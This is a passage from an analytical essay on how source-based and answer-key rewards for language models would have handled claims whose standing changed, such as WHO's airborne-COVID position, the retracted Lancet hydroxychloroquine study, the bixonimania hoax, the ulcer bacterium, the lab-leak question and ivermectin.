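Whether a disease spreads by droplets or aerosols affects what people should do. Droplets soon fall to the ground, so it helps to keep a distance and wash one's hands. Aerosols are smaller particles that can float for hours and build up indoors, so people also need ventilation and well-fitting masks.

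WHO was more careful in *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a brief for health workers dated 29 March. WHO wrote that the virus spreads "primarily" through droplets and contact, and that airborne spread might be possible during certain hospital procedures. Its main evidence was an analysis of 75,465 cases in China that reported no airborne transmission. It gave little weight to an experiment that found the virus in aerosols for up to three hours, because a powerful machine had produced the aerosols. It also noted that the American and European disease-control agencies recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for COVID-19 patients.

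Donald Milton, who studies airborne infection at the University of Maryland, objected the same day as the tweet. He told NPR that WHO's officials were "talking out of their hats" (*WHO Reviews 'Current' Evidence On Coronavirus Transmission Through Air*, Michigan Public, 2020). Milton argued that epidemiologists in the field cannot distinguish droplets from short-range aerosols. If he was right, the investigators behind the Chinese analysis would have reported no airborne transmission whether or not there was any, so their report had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and was almost worthless as evidence on this question.

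The direct evidence was mixed. One study found traces of the virus on the air outlets of patients' rooms, while another found little or none in the air in most areas of Wuhan hospitals. Nobody could be sure in March 2020 that the virus was airborne, but WHO had no good grounds for ruling it out. The tweet comes close to what Evans and colleagues call a negligent falsehood, because the agency's brief recorded reasons for doubt.

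In July, 239 scientists from 32 countries published an open letter asking WHO to recognise airborne spread. Benedetta Allegranzi, who coordinated its infection-prevention unit, acknowledged "emerging evidence", as Science News reported in *What you need to know about the airborne transmission of COVID-19*. She also defended the agency's caution on the grounds that airborne spread was plausible but unproven, according to Scientific American's *Mounting Evidence Suggests Coronavirus Is Airborne*. That would have justified saying "we don't know yet", but not "FACT". WHO then changed its position in stages, which a timeline called *Changing views of how COVID spreads* documents:

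| Date | WHO's position on everyday spread through the air |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | The virus is not airborne. |
| 9 July 2020 | Short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out". |
| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread can occur in such rooms. |
| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can remain suspended or travel farther than a metre. |
| 23 December 2021 | The virus spreads by "airborne transmission" at short and long range. |

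The full correction took almost 21 months. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the delay partly to an overcorrection against the belief, held for most of history, that bad air caused disease. In 1910 the American health official Charles Chapin argued that airborne spread was most unlikely, and his view became so dominant that for decades experts considered no important disease airborne. Jimenez and colleagues are not neutral, since one of them, Lidia Morawska, wrote the open letter with Milton. If they are right, though, much of the agreement about droplets came from shared training, so it was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent experts.

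WHO's error had other causes too. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, most members of WHO's expert group were hospital clinicians, who made limited use of the laboratory evidence on aerosols. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* describes how WHO's director-general called the virus airborne in February 2020, then apologised for using "the military word". The paper suggests that the tweet was partly a response to what looked like excessive caution during a global shortage of protective equipment. A grader that sees only the resulting statement cannot tell how much it was shaped by evidence and how much by the need to manage supplies.

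### What the rewards would have taught

Fact-checkers soon began judging claims by WHO's position. On 13 April 2020, the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files listed President Rodrigo Duterte's statement that the virus was airborne as one of two inaccurate claims, citing the WHO brief (*FACT CHECK*, 2020). Researchers built the same reliance on health authorities into training data. *Case Study on Detecting COVID-19 Health-Related Misinformation in Social Media* (2021) defines misinformation as inaccurate health information that "health organizations like WHO and CDC have discredited" (the CDC is the American disease-control agency).

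In April 2020, a reward for answers supported by WHO's pages would have trained a model to say that COVID-19 is not airborne. A reward for correct answers would have done the same if its answer key came from fact-checks. The better policy at the time was to leave the question out of the answer key, or to accept only an answer that acknowledged the dispute.

Chen and colleagues' support reward might have produced that answer. If the search had retrieved both the WHO tweet and the interview with Milton, a plain "yes" or "no" would have contradicted one of them and earned nothing. The model could still have earned the reward by answering that WHO ruled out airborne spread but some specialists disagreed. This works only if the search finds the interview, and a search that ranks official pages first may miss it.

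By 2022 both rewards should have favoured "yes". But the correction got much less publicity than the mistake. Jimenez and colleagues note that neither WHO nor the CDC announced the change in a press conference or major campaign. As late as March 2022, the word "airborne" was almost absent from WHO's public communications outside one web page. A support reward based on document counts would have drawn on many old pages with the wrong answer and few with the new one.

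### The Lancet and Surgisphere

On 22 May 2020 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a study by Mehra, Desai and colleagues on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were giving to COVID-19 patients. It covered about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers reported that the risk of dying was about a third higher among those who received the drug. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company that Desai ran. Within days the WHO paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its large trial.

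Contrary evidence appeared almost as fast. *The Guardian* noticed that the study counted 73 deaths in Australia by 21 April, when the country had recorded only 67. Surgisphere replied that it had assigned an Asian hospital to Australia by mistake. On 28 May more than 100 researchers published an open letter asking why the study did not name its hospitals or share its data. Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full dataset, and three of the four authors retracted the paper on 4 June, 13 days after it was published.

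Judging the study's statistics takes expertise, but anyone can compare a death count with an official total. Goldman's novice could have used this check, because it tests a claim directly without relying on the reputation of the journal or the authors.

The retraction did not settle whether the drug worked. RECOVERY, a British trial that assigned treatments at random, did that better. It announced on 5 June that hydroxychloroquine had no benefit for hospital patients. In the full results, 27.0% of patients who received the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of those who received usual care, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The *Lancet* paper had therefore supported several claims that later fared differently:

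| Claim | Supported on 25 May 2020? | How it looks after RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine does not save hospital patients. | Yes | True |
| It raises their risk of death by about a third. | Yes | Probably false |
| A study in *The Lancet* reported a higher risk of death. | Yes | True, but the authors retracted the study |

In late May, both a support reward and a correctness reward whose key was based on the journal would have reinforced all three claims. After the retraction, a crude support reward that withdrew credit from everything in the paper would have penalised the first claim for a day, although the claim was true. A correctness reward with a key based on RECOVERY would have reinforced the first claim and penalised the second. The third claim is about the source, and a model that made it in May would have been right under every key, as long as it later added that the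 paper had been retracted.

Retracting a paper does not change a model that has already learned from it. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to assess 217 widely discussed papers, 30 times each. All of the papers had been retracted or had other serious problems. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave 190 of the papers fairly high scores. They also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It answered positively about two-thirds of the time.

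A retracted paper can contain true claims, as the *Lancet* study did, so that last figure is not an error rate. The model was also small and is now old, and a current model that looks papers up would probably find more of the notices. The missing warnings are still good evidence that a model can learn a paper's content without learning what later happened to the paper.

### Labels with and without dates

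An answer key can inherit a source's mistake or be written after the correction, and each has its costs. Suppose three models had stated a probability on 28 March 2020 that COVID-19 spreads through the air in everyday settings. The Brier score gives them these penalties:

| Stated probability | Key written that day ("false") | Key written in 2022 ("true") |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
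| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The early answer key trains models to be certain of the wrong answer. The later key corrects this, but it can also penalise a model for an answer that was reasonable when given. In late May 2020, for example, someone who had read the *Lancet* paper and no criticism of it had good reason to think hydroxychloroquine was dangerous.

The later key also rewards luck. Rappler, a Philippine news site, examined a viral March 2020 graphic claiming that COVID-19 was "confirmed as airborne" and stayed in the air for eight hours. Nobody had confirmed this. Under the 2022 key, a model that believed the graphic and stated 100% confidence would get a perfect score on this question, ahead of one that weighed the evidence and stated 70%. Over many questions the careful model should score higher, because viral graphics are often wrong, so a developer needs a broad set of questions, not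 just famous reversals. If the model's training text continues past 2021, the question mostly tests whether it remembers the correction. To train judgment under uncertainty, the developer has to limit the model to what people could have read at the time.

Many datasets don't record enough to allow this. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) reports that much of the data on false claims lacks the date when someone made or checked the claim, so a label that was once right may now be wrong. *Not cool, calm or collected* (2023) acknowledges this problem in a dataset that labels support for the laboratory-origin hypothesis as misinformation. A single label can also cover several claims. One fact-checked statement used in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) combines the eight-hour claim with the claim that everyone must now wear masks everywhere, and the dataset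 labels the whole statement false. The label is defensible because there was no such mask rule, but a model trained on it could also learn that the virus does not stay in the air.

*ArCOV19-Rumors* (2020), a dataset of Arabic tweets, leaves out claims whose truth changed during data collection, such as "Pets do not catch COVID-19". This keeps the labels clean, but it also removes the questions on which official advice went out of date, so a model that always followed official advice would score higher than it should.

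A better method is to keep the dates. Suprem, Vaidya and colleagues collected COVID-19 misinformation in successive snapshots over 25 months for *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal* (2022), and found that even simple information about time made programs significantly better at classifying it. A dated key could also mark "WHO says COVID-19 is not airborne" as true in April 2020 and out of date in 2022, without endorsing the claim about the virus.

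Models can keep giving old answers after expert opinion changes. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tests eight language models on medical questions taken from systematic reviews, or summaries of all the research on a topic. Medical opinion had changed on 512 of the questions, and all eight models relied on outdated knowledge to some extent. Correcting a reference answer takes a minute, but a model trained on the old answer keeps the mistake until someone retrains it or gives it newer documents.

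### An invented disease

WHO and *The Lancet* had earned their reputations, but other falsehoods only appear to come from a reliable source. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania and attributed it to blue light from screens. She and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) under invented names. She also created a fake university because, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, universities rank highly as sources of information.

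The hoax contained obvious clues. One preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" for funding. It also has scientific mistakes that a careful reader could catch without checking the authors. The paper gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red, and mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI.

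In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and mentioned bixonimania after she had ruled out other explanations and brought up screens. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that researchers in India then cited the work in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made the disease look more credible to the models.

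The experiment is weak evidence that academic formatting makes chatbots more likely to repeat false claims, though many people have taken it as proof. The preprint with the made-up participants appeared on 6 May, after the April replies, so it cannot have caused them. She found that the models had picked up the blog posts too. She also did not test the same claim in casual posts alone, and the published accounts do not report how often the chatbots repeated the claim.

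The experiment is better evidence of what happens when nobody has contradicted a claim. Because she had invented the word, every page that used it described the disease as real. A support reward would have rewarded repeating the claim, just as GopherCite's raters accepted that Red Bull gives people wings. Chen and colleagues' reward would have done the same, since no page denied the claim. A correctness reward would have needed an answer key stating that the disease does not exist, and nobody would write that entry for a disease they had never heard of. A reward for abstaining when few independent sources exist would have handled this case better than any of these.

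### False advice in a hospital note

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested credible formats more systematically in *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They gave 20 models three kinds of text:

- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation that physicians had added
- 140 health myths from public forums
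- invented clinical cases that physicians had checked

The models had to say whether the text contained incorrect or fabricated medical information. In over 3.4 million runs, the researchers used a neutral prompt and ten others that presented the claim with a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to authority. (The researchers' own institution gives smaller figures, nine models and more than a million prompts, in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*.)

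Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models given the neutral prompt accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary advice.

The notes and the posts contained different claims, so the 37-point gap does not isolate the effect of format. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, the forum myths included one about putting garlic in the rectum. A model can reject that more easily than a mild suggestion about milk, in either format. To separate the effects of content and format, a study would have to present the same claims in both formats.

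The appeals to authority are a cleaner test, since the researchers changed only the framing. Models accepted more false claims overall when told that a senior clinician had confirmed them, though this made little difference for the forum myths. An appeal to popularity lowered acceptance by almost 20 points. So the models seem to defer to medical authority and distrust popular claims, which is a sensible ranking of sources even though it produced wrong answers here.

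It is hard to say how much of this deference is excessive. Real discharge notes are mostly right, and a model that summarises them should not dispute every unfamiliar instruction. In this test every note contained a false recommendation, so trusting the notes could only lower a model's score. However, the prompt asked the models to look for false information, and some did much better than others. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while some small models accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were usually below 25%. This fits Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, where newer and larger models were better at judging claims but not at judging outlets.

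### True stories with a false implication

A reward can also pay for accurate statements that leave readers with a false belief. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, published in *Science*, estimated how much different kinds of story lowered Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. Their method had three steps:

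1. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how reading various headlines changed people's stated intention to get vaccinated.
2. They used ratings from ordinary people and a machine-learning model to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links.
3. They multiplied each predicted effect by the number of Facebook users who had seen the link.

Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more harmful per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, about 0.3% of all views of vaccine-related links. One *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination reached nearly 55 million people. The researchers estimate that unflagged, vaccine-sceptical stories lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per user, about 46 times the 0.05-point drop from flagged misinformation.

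The *Tribune* story was accurate, and the death did need investigating, but readers can draw the wrong conclusion from it. If a million people each have a 0.1% chance of dying in a given year, about 38 will die in any two weeks, with or without a vaccine. Readers learn very little about the vaccine from a headline about one such death unless they also know how many deaths to expect.

A model that repeated the headline would earn both rewards, because the claim is true and the source is reliable. Mary likewise hid her date with Valentino by making a true remark about his mononucleosis. A grader could instead check whether readers of the answer end up with accurate beliefs, for example about the risk of dying from the vaccine. That would be harder to measure. The study measured intentions, not beliefs, and a story can lower someone's intention to get vaccinated without giving them a false belief.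 The ratio of 46 is also an extrapolation from experiments to what people saw on Facebook. But the difference in exposure alone is large enough to show that removing false claims would have left most of the sceptical material in place.

### Why one might still rely on sources

A list of mistakes by respected institutions doesn't show how often they err, because anyone who looks for such mistakes will find plenty. Measuring their error rate would require checking a random sample of their claims, and a sample from the sources that would replace them would be needed for comparison. The graphic that contradicted WHO was right that the virus is airborne, but it also reported a confirmation and a mask rule that did not exist. A model that learned from March 2020 to prefer viral graphics to WHO would almost certainly have become less accurate.

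In both pandemic cases, the people who noticed the mistakes also had good credentials or used good sources. Milton was a specialist, and *The Guardian* checked the *Lancet* study against recorded deaths. A support reward that required several independent, reliable sources might have detected both disputes. Asking another agency would not always help, though. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the CDC also stressed droplets at first. In September 2020 it posted a statement acknowledging airborne spread but removed it three days later, and it did not accept that inhaled aerosols were important until May 2021.

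Institutions also publish corrections, which most viral graphics never get. The time this takes varies enormously:

| Claim | Published | Corrected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine study | 22 May 2020 | 4 June 2020 | 13 days |
| COVID-19 is not airborne | 28 March 2020 | 23 December 2021 | 21 months |
| Bixonimania preprint | 6 May 2024 | 10 April 2026, in the withdrawal notice for *Bixonimania* | 23 months |

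How quickly a source corrects its mistakes matters a great deal for a support reward. Suppose an institution has 1,000 statements on its website and makes 20 new mistakes a year. On average, fewer than one statement will be wrong at any given time if it corrects each mistake after two weeks, but about 35 will be wrong if it takes 21 months. Developers choosing sources should therefore consider how quickly they correct mistakes as well as how often they make them.

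The developer also has to collect the corrections. Chen and colleagues saved their web pages before training began, so the reward takes little computation. But pages saved on 25 May 2020 would have included the hydroxychloroquine study without its retraction, and a model could have trained on them for years.

Corrections usually begin when someone doubts the source. In August 2025 Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn papers, described a case report in the journal *Medicine* about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Critics suspected that its images came from a satirical paper. The journal retracted the report a week later, along with five others by some of the same authors. If readers and models had trusted the journal, nobody would have compared the images.

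## When rejected or fringe claims turned out right

Reliable sources can also reject true claims. People who want claims judged on their content often cite stomach ulcers. For decades doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid, until two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, found that the main cause was a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. *Publish or perish* tells the popular, heroic version of the story, in which "nobody believed them", so Marshall swallowed the bacteria to prove his point.

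### How fringe was the ulcer bacterium?

*Managing dangerous liaisons* recounts that Warren, a pathologist, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples dating back to 1979, and that they tended to appear where the stomach lining was inflamed. Marshall, then a trainee doctor, helped him investigate. In 1983 *The Lancet* printed a letter from each of them, and in 1984 it published their study of 100 patients. They found the bacteria in 58 patients, including almost everyone with an ulcer, and concluded that the bacteria might be an important cause of ulcers.

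So the claim appeared in a leading medical journal from the start, but it still met resistance. An Australian gastroenterology society rejected Marshall's 1983 conference submission, though it accepted 56 of the 67 it received. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* reports that pathologists had been describing curved bacteria in the stomach since 1870, but others dismissed the bacteria as contaminants. It also reports that the 1984 hypothesis met great scepticism but was accepted within a few years.

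The older consensus had less evidence behind it than its age suggested. Many accounts attribute it to the American doctor Eddy Palmer, who examined samples from more than a thousand patients and reported in 1954 that he had found no such bacteria. But the stain he used makes these bacteria easy to miss, and Warren saw them clearly with a silver stain. If Palmer would probably have reported nothing whether or not the bacteria were there, his report was little evidence that they were absent (a likelihood ratio close to 1). *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* reports that researchers had already dropped the bacterial hypothesis before his paper appeared.

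The 1984 study couldn't show that the bacteria caused ulcers, because they might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. *Helicobacter pylori Infection and Upper Gastrointestinal Disorders* (Kate, Maroju and Ananthakrishnan, 2013) describes how Marshall and another researcher, Arthur Morris, each swallowed the bacteria and developed gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining). These results were good evidence that the bacteria cause gastritis, but they didn't show that the bacteria cause ulcers.

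Treatment trials gave much stronger evidence. In a 1988 trial by Marshall and colleagues, ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who still had the bacteria and in 21% of those who no longer did. Patients who clear an infection may differ in other ways from those who don't, so a better test assigns patients to treatments at random, as Hentschel and colleagues did with 104 patients in 1993. Ulcers returned within a year in 86% of the patients who received only an acid-reducing drug and in 8% of those who also received antibiotics.

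In 1994, a US National Institutes of Health panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacterium. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005. Ordinary practice changed more slowly than expert opinion. Tanenbaum (2005) writes in *Delayed Gratification* that it took decades for most doctors to prescribe antibiotics for ulcers.

Researchers therefore spent much of the 11 years between the letters and the consensus statement producing evidence that could persuade a careful sceptic. More open-minded colleagues might have run the trials sooner, but the results would still not have been available in 1984. A support reward based on that year's textbooks would have penalised a model for saying that bacteria might cause ulcers, while one that also accepted recent papers in *The Lancet* would have rewarded it. Neither should have rewarded saying that bacteria definitely cause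 ulcers, which needs qualifying even now. About half the world's population carries the bacterium, but most carriers never develop an ulcer, and painkillers such as aspirin cause many of the ulcers that the bacterium does not.

The Greek doctor John Lykoudis is a better example of a true outsider. He treated ulcers with antibiotics from the late 1950s, and a medical disciplinary committee fined him for it. Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises dubious treatments, has discussed his case as a test of how much implausibility should count against an outsider's claim. Lykoudis never isolated the bacterium or ran a controlled trial. Many ulcers heal for a while under other treatments (75% did in Hentschel's group without antibiotics), so his reports of recovered patients looked much like reports for treatments that don't work. Someone who ignored him in 1960 was wrong about ulcers but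 was following a reasonable policy for judging such reports.

### A laboratory origin for COVID-19

Evidence eventually settled the debate over ulcers, but it has not settled whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city with the first known cases. In one version of the laboratory hypothesis, a researcher caught a natural virus from a sample. In another, a virus that scientists had modified escaped. The main rival hypothesis is natural spillover, in which the virus passed to people from an animal.

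In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned suggestions of a non-natural origin for COVID-19 as conspiracy theories. On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped removing them on 26 May, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin.

The virus's origin had been an open question all along. IANS's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments* (2026) reports that in May 2020 analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, gave "equal weight" to a laboratory origin and a natural one. Their report remained classified for six years, so no support reward could have used it. Scientists' published opinions may also have looked more united than their private ones. Senator Rand Paul's *Featured Files* (2026), a partisan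 source, summarises a diary by Anthony Fauci, then a senior American health official. By Paul's account, about half of the scientists on a call in January 2020 thought the virus looked "constructed". Some of the virologists on the call have since said that further evidence changed their minds.

Facebook's rule covered the claim that the virus was man-made, which is narrower than many people remember, since a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory. But that claim was not settled either. In a declassified 2021 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community reported that most agencies thought, with low confidence, that the virus had not been genetically engineered. Two agencies considered the evidence insufficient to judge. The agencies were "divided" on the wider question of where the virus came from.

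They still disagree. The American positions in the first two rows come from a January 2025 memo. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for disclosure, obtained the memo through a lawsuit and describes it in *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study*.

| Body | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| CIA, FBI and US Department of Energy | A laboratory origin is more likely |
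| Four other US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | A natural origin is more likely |
| WHO's scientific advisory group (June 2025) | The available evidence suggests natural spillover, but all hypotheses remain open |
| The White House (2025) | A laboratory leak is the true origin |

The CIA changed its position on the origin of COVID-19 with low confidence, based on new analysis rather than new evidence (Fortune, 2025). WHO (2025) says that China has not shared the early genetic sequences or laboratory records that its advisers requested. In a 2024 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 168 experts gave, on average, a 77% probability to a natural origin and 21% to a research accident.

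The most recent official statements have not provided the missing evidence. ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, a June 2026 press release from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, treats a laboratory leak as established and accuses Fauci of helping to hide it. DiResta (2026), in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*, argues that the documents released with it establish neither claim, and that both a laboratory and a natural origin remain plausible.

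Facebook treated an open question as closed, and a model that declared a lab leak proven would make the same mistake in the other direction. A support reward would not reliably prevent this, because the rewarded answer would depend on whether the developer trusted the White House, the WHO or the intelligence memo. A correctness reward has no confirmed answer to grade against, and intelligence officials say there may never be one. Until there is, a grader can check whether a model reports the disagreement accurately, but not whether the probability it assigns to a leak is good.

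### Ivermectin

Ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasites, had more early support than most fringe treatments. In April 2020 Australian researchers reported that it had almost eliminated the coronavirus from infected cells in a dish within 48 hours, although at concentrations far above those that normal doses produce in people. Small trials then seemed to show large benefits. An Egyptian preprint reported about 90% fewer deaths, but its host site withdrew it in July 2021 after a student found copied text and apparently duplicated patient records. Some qualified intensive-care doctors promoted the drug, while health agencies advised against using it outside trials.

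Large trials that assigned patients to ivermectin or a placebo at random found little or no benefit:

| Trial | Patients | What the researchers measured | Ivermectin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOGETHER, Brazil (2022) | 1,358 | Hospital admission or a long emergency visit | 14.7% | 16.3% |
| ACTIV-6, United States (2022) | 1,591 | Typical time to recovery | 12 days | 13 days |
| ACTIV-6, higher dose (2023) | 1,206 | Typical time to recovery | 11 days | 11 days |

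The difference in the Brazilian trial was small enough to be due to chance. A British trial, PRINCIPLE, found that people who took ivermectin reported recovering about two days sooner, but they knew they were taking it. The drug did not clearly reduce hospital admissions or deaths.

Ivermectin may have reduced deaths in some early COVID-19 trials by treating a parasitic worm, *Strongyloides*. In a 2022 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Bitterman and colleagues found that trials of the drug showed fewer deaths mainly in regions where the worm is common. Doctors gave many COVID-19 patients steroids, which can make a *Strongyloides* infection fatal. Ivermectin kills the worm, so it could have saved some of these patients without affecting the virus.

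Early on, the claim that ivermectin treats COVID-19 would have been hard to tell apart, by content alone, from the claim that *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers. Both had a striking laboratory finding, encouraging results in some patients and sceptical authorities. Randomised trials later supported the *Helicobacter* claim but not the ivermectin one.

### Why remembered successes mislead

Textbooks and films retell the story of the ulcer bacterium, while people forget most failed fringe claims. The real success rate of such claims is unknown, but suppose outsiders make 1,000 claims that specialists reject, and 10 of them are true. If people remember half of the true claims but only one in 200 of the false ones, they will remember about five of each. Outsiders will then seem to have been right about half the time, although they were right only 1% of the time.

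Now suppose a judge ignores who made the claims and assesses the arguments and evidence. She is quite good at it, accepting 80% of the true claims and only 5% of the false ones:

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 8 | 49.5 |
| Rejects | 2 | 940.5 |

The judge accepts 57.5 claims on average, of which 8, or about 14%, are true. She makes 51.5 mistakes on average, compared with 10 for someone who rejects every claim. Her policy is better than rejecting everything only if missing a truth is more than about six times as bad as accepting a falsehood.

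Her judgment is more useful for deciding what to test. If researchers ran trials on only the claims she accepts, they would test fewer than 60 of the 1,000 and still find 8 of the 10 true ones. Warren and Marshall needed their claim tested in 1984, and testing could have helped them before anyone believed it.

The source also affects how likely a claim is to be true before anyone evaluates it. Suppose one in ten rejected claims is true when the people making them have published data in a leading journal. Out of 1,000 such claims, the same judge would accept 80 true ones and 45 false ones, so 64% of those she accepted would be true. Treating Warren and Marshall like anonymous posters would have ignored this information about the source.

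The choice of training questions can distort the model's confidence. If a developer builds a correctness reward from the ten or so claims that people remember, about half of those claims are true, and 94% of the ones the judge accepts will be true. A model trained on them would learn to state 94% confidence in accepted claims, even though only 14% of accepted claims in the full set would be true. It would learn to trust outsiders far too much even if every label in its answer key were accurate.

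### Doing one's own research

Neil Levy argues in *Do Your Own Research!* (2022) that ordinary people will usually do better by accepting expert testimony than by assessing specialist claims themselves. A layperson who studies a technical question doesn't know which findings have failed to replicate, which objections specialists have already answered or what is missing from her reading. Her belief is no more accurate than before if she ends up agreeing with the experts, and she is probably wrong if she ends up disagreeing. Levy adds that she may even lose her justification for a true belief if she meets a bad argument that she can't answer.

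Experiments support part of this. Aslett and colleagues, in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), asked people to assess recent news articles and told some to search the web first. Searching made people more likely to believe false articles, by about 19% in one experiment. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources, which suggests that those sources were part of the problem.

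Levy recommends exploratory inquiry, in which someone studies a subject to understand it better but does not expect to confirm or overturn the expert view. One objection is that nobody who followed this advice would catch an expert's mistake. Levy could answer that laypeople rarely catch such mistakes anyway. That answer fits the ulcer case, because Warren and Marshall had a microscope, patients and medical training. But journalists at *The Guardian*, who were not specialists, found an impossible death count in the *Lancet* hydroxychloroquine study. Laypeople should probably defer less on the parts of a claim that they can check directly, such as totals and quotations.

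Experts can also go wrong when they leave their own subject. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is about people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for many diseases. Ballantyne argues that trespassers should be much less confident than they usually are, because they often lack the other field's evidence or skills and are badly placed to notice what they lack.

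Many important questions belong to more than one field, and skills can sometimes transfer between fields. For example, Lidia Morawska, who helped write the scientists' open letter to WHO about airborne COVID-19, is a physicist, so a doctor might have said she was speaking outside her field. But how long a droplet floats is a question of physics, so clinicians who answered it confidently were also speaking outside their field. A grader that checked only whether a speaker had a medical degree would have favoured the wrong side.

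A language model may have read more of a field's literature than any layperson, and in more fields than any expert, but still judge claims poorly in some of them. Levy's argument depends on who is more often right when the novice and the expert disagree. A developer can measure this for a model in each field, using questions whose answers became known later. A model that is right in 30% of its disagreements with specialists should usually defer and mention its doubts, but one that is right in 70% of them should not, and rewarding it for always siding with the specialists would make it less accurate.

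### When an answer is more popular than people expect

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can sometimes find a truth only a minority knows, even without known answers to check people against. People give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

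Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Those who say no tend to know that many others get it wrong, so they expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore very high, and the actual share is lower. This makes the correct answer, "no", surprisingly popular, meaning that more people give it than predicted.

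Counting votes or weighting them by confidence cannot do the same job, as Prelec and colleagues prove with an idealised pair of questions. The second is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the example, everyone reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule from shared background knowledge and one private clue:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
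| Average confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence, so any method that uses only those must give both the same answer and get one wrong. Only the predictions differ, because people know how a typical person would vote if each answer were true, and the true answer gets more votes than it would if it were false.

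Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no judgments about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, partly because people mostly predicted close votes on the general knowledge questions, which left little room for surprise. On the 290 questions with confidence ratings, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

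The art prices show why a majority can be less accurate than its individual members. Art professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each leans toward a low price. When shown a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Counting votes meant counting this shared knowledge once per voter, much as someone who counts copied web pages counts the same report repeatedly. The surprisingly popular rule compensates by requiring only about 25% of votes to choose a high price.

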